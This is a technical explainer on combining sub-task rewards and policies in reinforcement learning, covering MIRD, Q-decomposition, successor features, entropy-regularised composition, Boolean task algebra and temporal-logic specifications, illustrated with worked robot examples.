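When nobody knows the right trade-off, the agent can keep a range of possible rewards instead of committing to one. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. A reward learned from her words conflicts with one learned from her actions, so at least one of them is wrong.

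To produce a candidate reward, the MIRD method draws a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of runs in which 30% come from an agent pursuing one reward and 70% from an agent pursuing the other. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would explain the whole set. Repeating this with other proportions gives a range of candidates.

Because the candidates come from behaviour, a reward with large values is less likely to outweigh the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also proved that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, an agent that pursues any of the candidates earns at least as much true reward on average as one that pursues the worse of the two original rewards.

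MIRD was tested in a small simulated kitchen, where flour can become dough or pasta, and dough can become cake or toast. The agent avoids actions that would stop it from satisfying other candidate rewards later. If one candidate reward is for cake only and the other is for toast only, the agent should make dough, which is useful for both, and then wait for more information. Of seven methods, MIRD and a variant of it were the least likely to let a larger toast reward outweigh the cake reward, although they sometimes did nothing.

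The variant MIRD-IF also includes rewards that take some features from one source and some from the other. Suppose both sources give pasta a small reward, but one gives cake a large reward and the other gives toast a large reward. If both large rewards are wrong, Alice wants pasta. An agent using MIRD-IF saves the flour in case they are, while an agent using MIRD makes dough. An agent that guards against more kinds of error can do less before it gets more information.

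A person has to choose the distribution of the random proportions, which expresses how far to trust each source, and a number that sets how much immediate reward the agent should give up to keep its options open. The method is also slow because each candidate requires a separate round of inverse reinforcement learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested it only in the toy kitchen.

This method is better suited to combining conflicting evidence about one goal than to combining two sub-tasks that both have to be done. Its target behaviour is a mix of the two originals only on average, much like choosing between them by coin toss. If one reward is for feeding the cat and another is for feeding the dog, a candidate can match the simulated runs by feeding only the cat on some days and only the dog on others.

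## Can the solutions to separate sub-tasks be added instead of the rewards?

If the designer has chosen the weights and the discount rate, and the agent has already learned each sub-task, the agent could add up the Q-values and take the action with the highest total, without training a new policy on the summed reward. This works if all the Q-values describe the same policy, but each sub-task's Q-values usually describe the best policy for that sub-task alone.

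### Values add for one policy but not for the best policies

If the agent's policy is fixed, its values for two separate rewards add up exactly to its value for the summed reward, because the agent passes through the same states whichever reward we count.

The best values don't add, because reaching each one may take a different policy. The best policy for the sum can't earn more on any sub-task than that sub-task's own best policy does. It follows that

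best value of the sum ≤ sum of the best values

Adamczyk and colleagues include this among their bounds, for any weights that aren't negative.

In this made-up example, a robot has to visit both ends of a corridor with eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 2. Each end has a module that charges 1 per step until the robot gets there, and there is no discounting. The modules' best Q-values are:

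| First move | Left-end module | Right-end module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −2 | −10 | −12 |
| Right | −4 | −8 | −12 |

The sums tie here and in every other cell between the ends, because each step takes the robot one cell closer to one end and one cell further from the other. But moving left is better here. If the robot visits the left end first, it gets there after 2 steps and reaches the right end after 12, for a total of −14. If it visits the right end first, it reaches the two ends after 8 and 18 steps, for a total of −26. Both sums are too high because each module's value is correct only if the robot heads straight for that module's end from the next step on. A robot that breaks the ties at random takes 16 steps on average to reach an end, although the nearer one is 2 steps away.

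Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor when the added values make standing still look best there, as in their earlier example with two goals. In another of their examples, an agent has a wall on one side and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Moving toward one fruit takes the agent further from the other two and gives a total of γ + 2γ³. Bumping into the wall leaves all three fruits two steps away and gives 3γ². The total for bumping into the wall is higher at any discount rate γ between 0.5 and 1, so the agent does it forever.

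They proved that there are no attractors if no action is worse for any module than losing a turn. Scheduling can meet this condition if each module handles one job and work on one job doesn't set back another. Moving around a map doesn't meet it. A low discount rate also prevents attractors when every move has a predictable result, can be undone and brings no negative reward. With four possible moves, a rate of 1/3 or less is enough. But lowering the discount rate can change which plan is best.

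### Learning from what the agent actually does

Russell and Zimdars proposed a different remedy in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The agent still takes the action with the highest total, but the modules learn differently. After each step, a module moves its estimate for the last action toward a target, and two standard algorithms use different targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (the module's highest Q-value in the next state)

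Sarsa: reward + γ × (the module's Q-value for the action the agent takes next)

With Q-learning, each module learns the value of its own best policy, and the sums are wrong, as they were in the corridor. Sarsa modules all learn the value of the policy the agent is following, so their values add exactly. Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent then learns the best policy for the whole task. Laroche and colleagues give a short proof for modules that all see the complete state. They show that if each module uses the action with the highest total value as the next action, the modules' Sarsa updates add up to the Q-learning update for the whole task.

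Suppose the robot in the corridor starts with a policy of always visiting the right end first. In cell 1, the modules' totals under this policy are −12 for moving left and −28 for moving right, so the robot switches to moving left there. In cell 2, this raises the total for moving left from −30 to −14, which is higher than the −26 for moving right, so the robot switches there too. The change spreads to other cells until the robot visits the nearer end first from every cell.

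The drawback is that the modules are no longer independent. Their Q-values depend on how the agent behaves with this particular set of modules and weights. If a programmer replaces one module, the agent behaves differently and the others have to relearn their Q-values.

Each module also has to predict what the agent will do next, which is difficult if its input covers only part of the state. A food module whose input leaves out the wolf can't predict when the rabbit will turn and run. Laroche and colleagues have no proof that learning converges in such cases, though it did in all their experiments.

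They tested this on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man with about 10²⁸ states. Each fruit module received only the player's position and whether its own fruit was still there. When the modules learned their own best policies with a discount rate of 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a rate of 0.4, it played almost perfectly. Modules that estimated the player's actual choices also led to near-perfect play, with a rate of 0.9. They handled noisy rewards much better, outperforming the 0.4 version even when their noise had 100 times the variance.

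A third version avoided attractors by having each module compute its values as if all later moves would be random, but it rarely ate all the fruit. An agent using these values stays away from places where random moves would be dangerous, such as a bridge.

### Reusing old policies with new weights

Another way to make the values add is to keep the old policies and work out what each would earn on the new task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from rewards that are weighted sums of shared features:

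reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

A feature φ is a number that describes what happened in one step, such as 1 if the robot touched lava and 0 otherwise. The sub-tasks' own rewards can also serve as features. A policy's successor features, written ψ, are the discounted totals of these features that the agent can expect if it takes a given action and then follows that policy. Because values add for a fixed policy,

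Q = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …

Once the agent has learned a policy's successor features, it can calculate the policy's value under any weights without further training.

The agent chooses actions on a new task using generalised policy improvement, or GPI. It calculates each action's Q-value under every old policy and takes the action with the highest Q-value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting policy does at least as well as every old policy from every state. It can do better than all of them because it can follow different old policies in different states. If the Q-values are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

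The earlier shortcut example, with a discount rate of 0.9, shows what the guarantee does not cover. Suppose the robot has learned one policy for charging and another for staying off the lava. The first takes the shortcut through the lava, and the second never charges.

| Policy | Charging | Lava | Value if lava costs 0.5 | Value if lava costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −0.09 |
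| Stay off the lava | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe path (not learned) | 0.39 | 0 | **0.39** | **0.39** |

If the penalty for lava is 0.5, GPI sends the robot through it. If the penalty is 1, the robot avoids the lava, but GPI gives it no reason to head for the charger. The safe path is better in both cases, but GPI can't compute its value because neither old policy would take it from the start.

Barreto and colleagues also limit how far GPI can fall short of the best policy for the new task:

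loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φmax × distance + ε)

Here, φmax is the greatest length of the feature vector, and the distance is measured from the new weights to the closest weights the agent has trained on. In the example with a lava cost of 0.5, φmax is 1 and the distance is 0.5, so the limit on the loss is 10 even with perfect Q-values. The actual loss is about 0.03. No policy in the example can earn more than 1, so the limit is too loose to be useful here. Training on weights closer to the new ones would lower it.

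In the main experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to reach a goal, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The rewards for three classes of objects changed every 20,000 steps, when a new task began, for a total of 250 tasks. Agents using successor features earned more than twice as much reward on average as a method that reused old policies in another way, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

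In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four targets also got better at reaching eight others. This required some advance knowledge of the other eight, because the features included the distance to each of the twelve targets.

The new reward has to be a weighted sum of the features the agent has learned about. If the features are "holding the cup" and "at the table", no weights can give a reward only when both are true. The designer would have to add "holding the cup at the table" as a feature before training. The grid robot's drying rule needs a feature for recharging while wet, and a state that includes whether the robot is wet.

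### Successor features since 2025

Successor features are now commonly used to build agents that take on new tasks without further training, known as zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes "universal" successor features as one of the most popular frameworks for this. GPI is also still in use. For instance, *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the main way to transfer skills.

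Universal successor features replace the small collection of old policies with one network that takes the weights as an input. The network trains on many different weights and learns the best policy for each. In the shortcut example, it could learn the safe path, because that path is best for some of the weights it would train on.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible errors into three kinds. The agent may not find the best policy among those it has learned, the reward may not be a weighted sum of the features, and the learned values may be inaccurate. Universal successor features remove the first kind of error but can make the learned values less accurate, because the network has to learn so many policies. In a small test on a four-room grid, the methods had similar total errors, and a method with less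 of one kind usually had more of another.

Di Ventura and colleagues call the need to choose features in advance "the curse of φ". Newer methods learn the features and the predictions together. One of these, the forward-backward representation, can in theory handle any reward. It converts each reward into a list of numbers by multiplying the reward in each state by that state's learned features and averaging over states, so the list for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their lists. The agent adds the sub-tasks' lists and gets a policy for the combined task from the network, without using the sub-tasks' own policies.

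That policy isn't always the best one the network has learned. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) adds a step that searches for a better one and reports improvements over an earlier forward-backward method on a simulated humanoid.

All these methods assume that actions have the same effects in the new task as in the old ones. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, so a robot could, for example, reuse on a slippery floor what it learned on a dry one. The paper's version of the limit on GPI's loss includes the difference between the old and new effects of actions. On a grid, the method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6% on new combinations of rewards and effects, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features.

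### Rewarding an agent for randomness

Some researchers have made the solutions easier to combine by also rewarding the agent for acting unpredictably. The agent maximises its return plus α times the entropy of its choices, which measures how random they are. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where the Q-values include the future rewards for randomness. If α is 1, the agent takes an action about 2.7 times as often as one whose Q-value is 1 lower.

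For "either task will do", Todorov found an exact rule in 2009. It combines the two values with a soft maximum:

α × log(exp(Q₁/α) + exp(Q₂/α))

If the values are 3 and 1 and α is 1, the result is 3.13, and it approaches the ordinary maximum, 3, as α approaches 0. The rule is exact because, in the problems Todorov studied, the exponentials of the values obey linear equations, whose solutions can be added. The sub-tasks must end in the same set of states and differ only in the rewards they give there, and those rewards must also be combined with the soft maximum. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, credit van Niekerk and colleagues with showing in 2019 that exact "or" composition also works in soft Q-learning, a common method for training such agents.

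Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that robots more often need to do both tasks, such as moving to a target and avoiding an obstacle. They average the two tasks' Q-values. This average is never lower than the optimal value for the averaged reward, but it can be too high by an amount that depends on how much the two policies disagree in future states. They also give an upper bound on how much return the robot loses by acting on the average, although they call this bound "likely quite loose".

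Randomness helps because each policy learns many ways to do its own task, and some of them also suit the other task. In one simulation, a policy learned to push a disc to a line running down the table, and another learned to push it to a line running across. Each policy could leave the disc anywhere along its line, so it learned to reach many positions. The combined policy pushed the disc to the point where the lines crossed, without further training. On three such tasks, the combined policies had average errors of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15, about the same as the 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18 of policies trained directly on the combined tasks. Policies trained without the reward for randomness also combined fairly well, even though the limit on the loss doesn't cover them.

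Haarnoja and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks, and separately to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it on all ten runs but still stacked the blocks on three. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks on all ten runs. This was a favourable case because the avoidance policy's reward also encouraged it to move toward the target block, so the two policies already agreed on much of the route. Ten successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

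### Correcting the average

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) showed that averaging overestimates the return on the combined task and GPI underestimates it. Averaging assumes that the agent can get the best return on both tasks at once, while GPI scores each action as if the agent will follow a single old policy from then on.

The junction from the first section illustrates both failures. Each turn is worth 9 for one task and 2 for the other, while going straight on is worth 6 for each, so averaging sends the robot straight on. But suppose the robot can collect only one task's reward on any road. Going straight on then brings an average of 3 across the two tasks, while turning brings 4.5. GPI correctly chooses to turn, because it scores each road by what the old policies would collect there.

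Now suppose one route along the straight road collects both rewards, but each old policy takes a different route that collects only its own reward. Going straight on is then worth 6, as the average indicates, but GPI still scores it at 3 and makes the robot turn.

Hunt and colleagues correct the average by learning how far it is too high:

best Q = b × Q₁ + (1 − b) × Q₂ − C

Here, b is the weight on the first task, and C adds up the policies' disagreement over future steps. For a choice between left and right, with b = 0.5 and α = 1, two policies that both choose at random add nothing to C. If one policy goes left 90% of the time and the other 10%, the choice adds 0.51 before discounting. At 99% and 1%, it adds 1.61. The amount grows without limit as the policies become certain of opposite actions.

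With the exact C, the formula gives the best values for the combined task. The agent can learn C from its experience on the separate tasks, without having observed one task's reward while practising the other. In the experiments, the corrected average did as well as or better than the other methods on every task. But C depends on the weights, and it becomes much harder to estimate with more than two tasks, whereas GPI can combine any number of tasks.

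*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, by Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, extends the correction to any way of combining the rewards. It proves that the gap between an old solution and the new one is the solution of another reinforcement learning problem. With only one old task, the reward in that problem is the difference between the new and old rewards, and the agent is penalized for departing from its old policy. The agent must still solve this problem in the same environment, but in the experiments it learned faster when it started from the old solution.

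The bounds on the combined values can also help if an engineer trains the agent further. In their paper on those bounds, Adamczyk and colleagues used them during training to clip estimates that were impossibly high or low, and the agent learned more efficiently.

### A small loss can still mean stepping in lava

Most of these guarantees limit how much return the agent loses, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' objection about lava applies to them too. In the shortcut example with a lava cost of 0.5, GPI's return is only 0.03 below the best policy's, but the robot walks through lava on every run.

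One answer is to make the lava penalty much larger. GPI then protects against touching lava, because one of the old policies never touches it and so has a value of 0, and the combined policy must do at least as well. The combined policy can gain at most 0.81 from charging, so its expected lava penalty can't be more than 0.81. If the penalty is 100 per touch, the expected discounted number of touches is at most 0.0081.

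This calculation requires accurate Q-values. Suppose they can be off by up to 1, which is only 1% of the lava penalty. With a discount rate of 0.9, the guarantee weakens by 2 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and the limit on touches rises from 0.0081 to 0.21. A larger penalty doesn't help if the errors grow in proportion to it.

Policies that act randomly also have the problem that they never rule out any action completely. Suppose a robot walks beside lava and can either go straight on or step into it. Stepping in lowers the Q-value by 10 on the lava task and makes no difference on the other task, so the averaged Q-values differ by 5. If α is 1, the robot steps into the lava with a probability of 0.7% at each step, which gives about a 49% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Always taking the action with the highest averaged value would keep this robot out of the lava, but Haarnoja and colleagues'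 limit on the loss doesn't apply to such a policy.

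## When can sub-tasks be combined with "and", "or" and "not"?

Under strict conditions, an agent can combine what it has learned with no loss. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman proved that under these conditions the agent can solve any combination of its tasks built from "and", "or" and "not", such as "blue or square, but not both", without further training. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same operations to help agents follow instructions in ordinary language.

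### Tasks that differ only in their goals

The result covers undiscounted tasks that meet these conditions:

- The tasks share one world, with the same states and the same actions.
- An action taken in a given state always has the same outcome.
- A run ends when the agent reaches one of a fixed set of goal states, which is the same for every task.
- The tasks differ only in what the goals pay. Every other step has the same reward in all of them.
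- Each goal pays one of two amounts, a high one if it counts for the task and a low one if it doesn't.

The last condition makes the tasks obey all the laws of Boolean logic, such as the law that nothing satisfies "A and not A". The agent can combine its solutions without this condition.

In this made-up example, a robot stands where three corridors meet. The kitchen is 2 steps away, the study 5 and the bedroom 3. Each step gives a reward of -1, and the run ends when the robot enters a room. The robot has learned two tasks. One is to go to a room with a charger (the kitchen or the study), and the other is to go to a quiet room (the study or the bedroom). Entering a room adds 10 if the room fits the task and 0 if it doesn't.

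"And" takes the smaller of the two tasks' rewards, and "or" takes the larger. "Not" reflects a reward between those of the best task, where every room pays 10, and the worst task, where every room pays 0:

not R = (best + worst) − R

For "charger and quiet", only the study gives a reward of 10. For "not charger", the kitchen and the study give (10 + 0) − 10 = 0, and the bedroom gives 10.

Averaging the rewards instead would give the kitchen and the bedroom a reward of 5 each. The robot would still choose the study, for a return of 10 − 5 = 5. But if the study were 8 steps away, its return would drop to 2, and the robot would choose the noisy kitchen, for a return of 5 − 2 = 3. *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (Nangue Tasse, 2024) gives an example where the averaged reward is very different from the true "and" after only three operations.

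The meaning of "not" depends on how the designer sets up the rewards. Nangue Tasse describes a robot arm that packs up to ten red and ten blue objects into a bin. If the reward rises with each red object in the bin, the negation of "pack all the red objects" is "take all the red objects out". If the reward is all or nothing, the negation is "leave at least one red object out". A person who says "don't pack the red ones" could mean either.

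### Why ordinary Q-values are not enough

An ordinary Q-value reflects only the best goal for its own task, which is usually the nearest. From the junction, the best room for charging is the kitchen and the best quiet room is the bedroom, so the robot may learn very little about the study, the only room that serves both tasks. Taking the smaller of the two Q-values then goes wrong:

| First step toward | Charger | Quiet | Smaller value |
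|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Study | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Bedroom | 6 | 7 | **6** |

A step toward the bedroom is worth 6 for charging because the robot could then turn back and reach the kitchen in 4 steps total. The robot therefore steps toward the bedroom. From there, the same calculation gives 6 for turning back and 5 for going on, so it returns to the junction and repeats the loop without ever reaching the study.

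"Or" doesn't have this problem, because the robot only needs the nearest room that serves either task. This is why *Will it Blend?* could solve "or" exactly with ordinary Q-values.

### A value for every goal

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman replace the ordinary value function with an extended one. For each state, action and goal, including goals that don't count for the task, it stores the expected return from taking that action and then heading for that goal.

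To learn these values, the agent trains on the task's reward, except that it receives a large penalty if it ends a run at a goal other than the one it was heading for. The penalty is at least D times the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, where D is the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. Without the penalty, a charging robot that was supposed to practise reaching the study would stop at the kitchen, which gives the same reward and is nearer.

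From the junction, the extended values are:

| Task | Kitchen | Study | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | **8** | 5 | −3 |
| Quiet | −2 | 5 | **7** |
| Charger and quiet | −2 | **5** | −3 |
| Charger or quiet | **8** | 5 | 7 |
| Not charger | −2 | −5 | **7** |
| Exactly one of the two | **8** | −5 | 7 |

The robot learns the first two rows and calculates the others from them and from the values for the best and worst tasks. For each task, it then goes to the room with the highest value in that task's row. For "charger and quiet", that is now the study.

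The calculation is exact because the best route to a room is the same in every task. Each value is therefore the penalty for the route plus the reward for reaching the room. For the kitchen, the smaller of −2 + 10 and −2 + 0 is −2 plus the smaller reward. Combining the values therefore gives the same result as combining the rewards and training from scratch.

### The original experiments

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman first tested the method on a grid with four rooms and a goal in the centre of each. The agent received a reward of −0.1 for each step and 2 for reaching a goal that counted in the current task. It learned two base tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. By combining these, it could solve all 16 tasks that differ in which goals count. In one of them, "neither top nor left", the agent must go to the bottom-right room, which counted in neither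 base task.

K base tasks can be combined into 2^(2^K) tasks using "and", "or" and "not", compared with 2^K − 1 using only "or". Extended values took more experience to learn than ordinary ones, but only by a constant factor. In a version with 40 goals, the agent needed 7 base tasks (the paper's formula gives 6), while the method limited to "or" needed 40.

The second test was a video game in which the agent saw only the screen, at 84 by 84 pixels. It had to collect one of six objects, which came in two shapes and three colours. Neural networks learned the extended values for collecting blue objects and for collecting squares. The agent could then combine these values to collect an object that was blue, square or both, a blue square, or an object that was blue or square but not both.

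They also deliberately broke the conditions in the four rooms by adding a small bonus for being near a goal, letting each task end only at its own goals, or doing both. They ran each version 100,000 times. All 16 combined policies were optimal when the conditions held, and most were still optimal or very close to it when the conditions were broken. The same was true when the agent sometimes slipped in a direction it hadn't chosen. In the video game, the method still worked when the objects moved to new places for every run and the run ended as soon as the agent touched an object that counted toward the task.

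These violations were fairly mild. The bonus was at most 0.1 per step, for example, while a goal paid 2.

### Two learned functions are enough

In the table of extended values, every number is either the room's value in the best task (8, 5 and 7) or its value in the worst task (−2, −5 and −3). In June 2026, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that this is always true under the algebra's conditions. An agent that has learned the best and worst tasks can therefore assemble the extended values for any other task without further learning.

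It does so by combining lists of goals. The charger list contains the kitchen and study, and the quiet list contains the study and bedroom, so "and" keeps only the study. The agent takes the study's value from the best task and the values of the kitchen and bedroom from the worst task. This gives −2, 5 and −3, as before.

With 16 goals, the original method learns six functions, four for the base tasks and two for the best and worst tasks. Two functions are enough to cover the same 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tasks.

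Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman with noticing the pattern in an earlier paper, *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022). Nangue Tasse also states in his thesis that two functions are enough. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof added a full account of the consequences and tested whether the extra functions might still help in practice.

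Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found no lasting benefit from the extra functions. On grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, both methods reached the optimal policy, but the one with two functions reached it sooner, even though the original method used more training in total because each function got the same amount. They suspect the original method was slower because taking the larger or smaller of two half-learned values mixes their errors. In the video game, the original method needed less training per function but more overall, and both methods ended with similar returns. In a grid-world office and on a simulated robot with continuous movements, the extra functions also didn't help skill machines, which carry out such combinations in order.

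Looking up values was also faster than calculating with them. The agent still has to find out which goals count in a new task. In the 2022 paper, it does this by recording the reward it receives when it reaches each goal.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The proofs depend on the best route to a goal being the same in every task. This can fail if the robot sometimes slips. For example, its route to the study might pass an open kitchen door. If the kitchen is also a goal, the robot can take the shortest path past the door, but if it isn't, the robot should stay farther from the door in case it slips inside.

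Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof constructed an extreme case. An agent makes a single choice, and there is one action for every set of goals. The action for A and B, for example, takes the agent to one of those two at random. An action for k goals costs 0.5/k². (The paper's definition omits the minus sign, but its proof treats this as a cost.) A goal pays 1 if it counts and 0 if it doesn't. With three goals, these are some of the agent's options when the task is "A or B":

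| Action | Chance of a goal that counts | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A, B | 100% | 0.125 | **0.875** |
| A, C | 50% | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| A, B, C | 67% | 0.056 | 0.611 |

Each non-empty set of goals that count has its own best action, so three goals need seven actions and 16 goals need 65,535. No method that picks from the Q-values of a small collection of policies can choose the best action for every set. In the example, the extended values would make the agent choose the action for A alone or B alone, which gives a return of 0.5. They penalise the action for both because an agent heading for A would end up at B half the time.

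Real tasks are unlikely to be this bad. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also made the agent slip on their grids, with a probability of up to 50% per move. Both methods stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare, but fell short of it when slips were common, and the original method fell further.

The gap was larger for tasks that used "not" more. With 16 goals and a slip probability of 50%, the original method's return was 0.51 lower than the newer method's when 20–40% of the terms in a task were negated, and 1.34 lower when 60–80% were. These differences are large, since the reward for reaching a goal that counted was 2. The differences disappeared in the video game, where only one of the five tasks contained a "not".

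"Not" is more sensitive to learning errors than "and" or "or" because it adds and subtracts three learned values. Nangue Tasse proved that if every learned value is within ε of the truth, "and" and "or" keep the error within ε, but "not" can raise it to 3ε. For tasks with two possible rewards, he suggests a different "not" that compares a learned value with the best task's value and the worst task's value, then returns whichever is farther away. This keeps the error within ε.

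His thesis also has a guarantee for worlds with uncertain outcomes, but it is weak. If more than one goal counts, the agent may lose up to 2/(1 − γ) times the difference between the two rewards, even with perfectly learned values. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a discount rate γ of 0.95, that limit is 40, although no policy in that setting can get more than 1. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the guarantee.

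### The units agree by assumption

The algebra avoids the problem of reward scales by requiring all tasks to have the same step rewards and the same two possible final rewards. It therefore gives up universality, one of the conditions in Bhat and colleagues' theorem.

If another engineer had written the quiet task with rewards of 20 for quiet rooms and 10 for other rooms, the robot would behave exactly as before on that task alone. But its values for the three rooms would be 8, 15 and 17, and taking the smaller value for each room in "charger and quiet" would give 8, 5 and −3. The robot would go to the kitchen, which isn't quiet. If the engineer had instead multiplied all the original rewards by ten, "charger or quiet" would send the robot to the bedroom, although the kitchen is nearer.

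Rewards learned from separate demonstrations can easily differ in these ways, so the robot can't combine them like this as they stand. Lists of goals have no units, so combining them instead avoids the mismatch, as long as someone can say which goals belong on each list.

The size of the rewards still matters. In the four rooms, the agent receives 2 for stopping at a goal that counts, −0.1 for stopping at one that doesn't, and −0.1 for each step. It therefore does better to stop at a goal that doesn't count if the nearest one that does is more than 21 steps further away. If the instructions contradict each other, no goal counts, and the best policy is to go to the nearest goal. A designer who wants the agent to stay where it is in that case has to check for contradictions separately.

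If touching lava ends the grid robot's run, lava is a goal that doesn't count, and the penalty for ending at the wrong goal keeps the robot off it on the way to a charger. But with only two possible rewards for ending a run, lava can't have a lower reward than any other goal that doesn't count. A robot next to lava and far from any charger could therefore get the highest return by stepping in.

If touching lava doesn't end the run, it has to carry the same reward in every task, so "avoid lava" can't be a separate sub-task. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the algebra is designed for finding the shortest path to a goal. In *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2025) extend it to goals with more than two possible rewards, so lava could have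 a lower reward than an ordinary wrong goal. They still assume that outcomes are certain and that all tasks share the same endings and step rewards. The drying rule doesn't fit either version, because it depends on the robot's past and the algebra combines only the places where a run can end.

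## Can sub-tasks be learned from demonstrations as yes-or-no conditions?

A condition on a whole run can express the drying rule, because the run includes the robot's past. In 2018, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proposed that robots learn such conditions, called specifications, from demonstrations instead of learning numerical rewards. Specifications are sets of runs, so they have no units to reconcile.

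### The drying rule as a set of runs

A specification assigns a run 1 if it belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. As in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' task algebra, "A and B" equals the smaller of A's and B's values, and "A or B" equals the larger. "If A, then B" equals the larger of 1 − A and B.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write their conditions in temporal logic, which adds a few symbols for time to ordinary logic:

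- **H a** ("historically a"): a has been true at every step so far.
- **P a** ("once a"): a has been true at some step so far.
- **a S b** ("a since b"): b has been true at some step, and a has been true at every step after the last time b was.

"Recharge and avoid lava" is then

H(¬red) ∧ P(yellow)

and the drying rule is

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

In words, whenever the robot is on a yellow tile and has ever been on a blue one, it must have visited a brown tile since it was last on blue. The run blue, brown, yellow satisfies the rule. The run brown, blue, yellow breaks it, because the robot dried off on brown before it got wet on blue. The run blue, yellow, brown also breaks it, because the H requires the rule to hold at every step and it fails at the second, before the robot has dried off.

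To give the robot both sub-tasks, the engineer joins the two formulas with another "and".

### Comparing demonstrations with chance

The method learns a condition by comparing how often the demonstrations satisfy it with how often random actions would. For example, five runs that all reach a charger are strong evidence of a charging task only if a robot moving at random would rarely reach one.

For a given condition, let p be the share of runs in which the demonstrator satisfies it, and q the share in which a robot acting at random would. The method assumes as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond p. By the principle of maximum entropy, this means choosing the most spread-out distribution over runs that has the right success rate:

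P(run) = w × exp(λφ) / Z

Here, w is the probability that the world responds to the robot's actions as it did in that run, and φ is 1 if the run satisfies the condition and 0 if not. The number λ is set so that the success rate is p, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Because φ has only two values, the formula multiplies the random probability of every successful run by one factor and that of every failed run by another. Successful runs have a total probability of q under random actions and must have a total of p for the demonstrator, which determines both factors:

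successful run: P(run) = P_random(run) × p/q

failed run: P(run) = P_random(run) × (1 − p)/(1 − q)

For example, if p is 90% and q is 10%, the demonstrator is nine times as likely as a random robot to produce any given successful run and one ninth as likely to produce any given failed run.

The last step is to multiply these probabilities over all n demonstrations. The random probabilities are the same whichever condition we are testing, so they cancel when we compare conditions. If we estimate p as the share of the demonstrations that satisfy the condition, what remains is

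score = (p/q)^(np) × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(n(1 − p))

The logarithm of this score is n times the KL divergence between the two success rates.

A condition and its opposite get the same score, because the score depends only on how far the demonstrations' rate of satisfying a condition is from the rate for random actions. If every demonstration avoids the lava, "touch lava" scores as well as "avoid lava". To prevent this, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule out any condition that the demonstrations satisfy less often than random actions would, and they give the remaining conditions equal prior probability.

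Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy two conditions, and random actions satisfy the first 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The first condition scores (1/0.1)⁵ = 100,000 and the second scores (1/0.5)⁵ = 32, so the evidence favours the first by 5⁵ = 3,125 to 1.

The demonstrations don't have to be perfect. If one of the five had failed the first condition, that condition's score would be (0.8/0.1)⁴ × (0.2/0.9), or about 910, still 28 times the second condition's score.

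However, the formula does not prevent overfitting. The set containing only the five demonstrated runs is also a specification, and it would get a very high score because random actions would almost never satisfy it. The method gives sensible answers only if the list of candidates excludes such specifications.

### Searching by implication

Finding p only requires checking the demonstrations, but finding q requires working out what share of all possible random runs would satisfy the condition. This is much harder, so the search tries to calculate q for as few candidates as possible.

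The search doesn't have to score every condition, because some conditions imply others. Every run that satisfies "reach a charger without touching lava" also satisfies "reach a charger", so random actions can't satisfy the first more often than the second. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, then p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy a condition, is the same for both, and the stricter condition must score at least as high. The search can then skip the looser one without calculating q, the rate at which random actions satisfy it.

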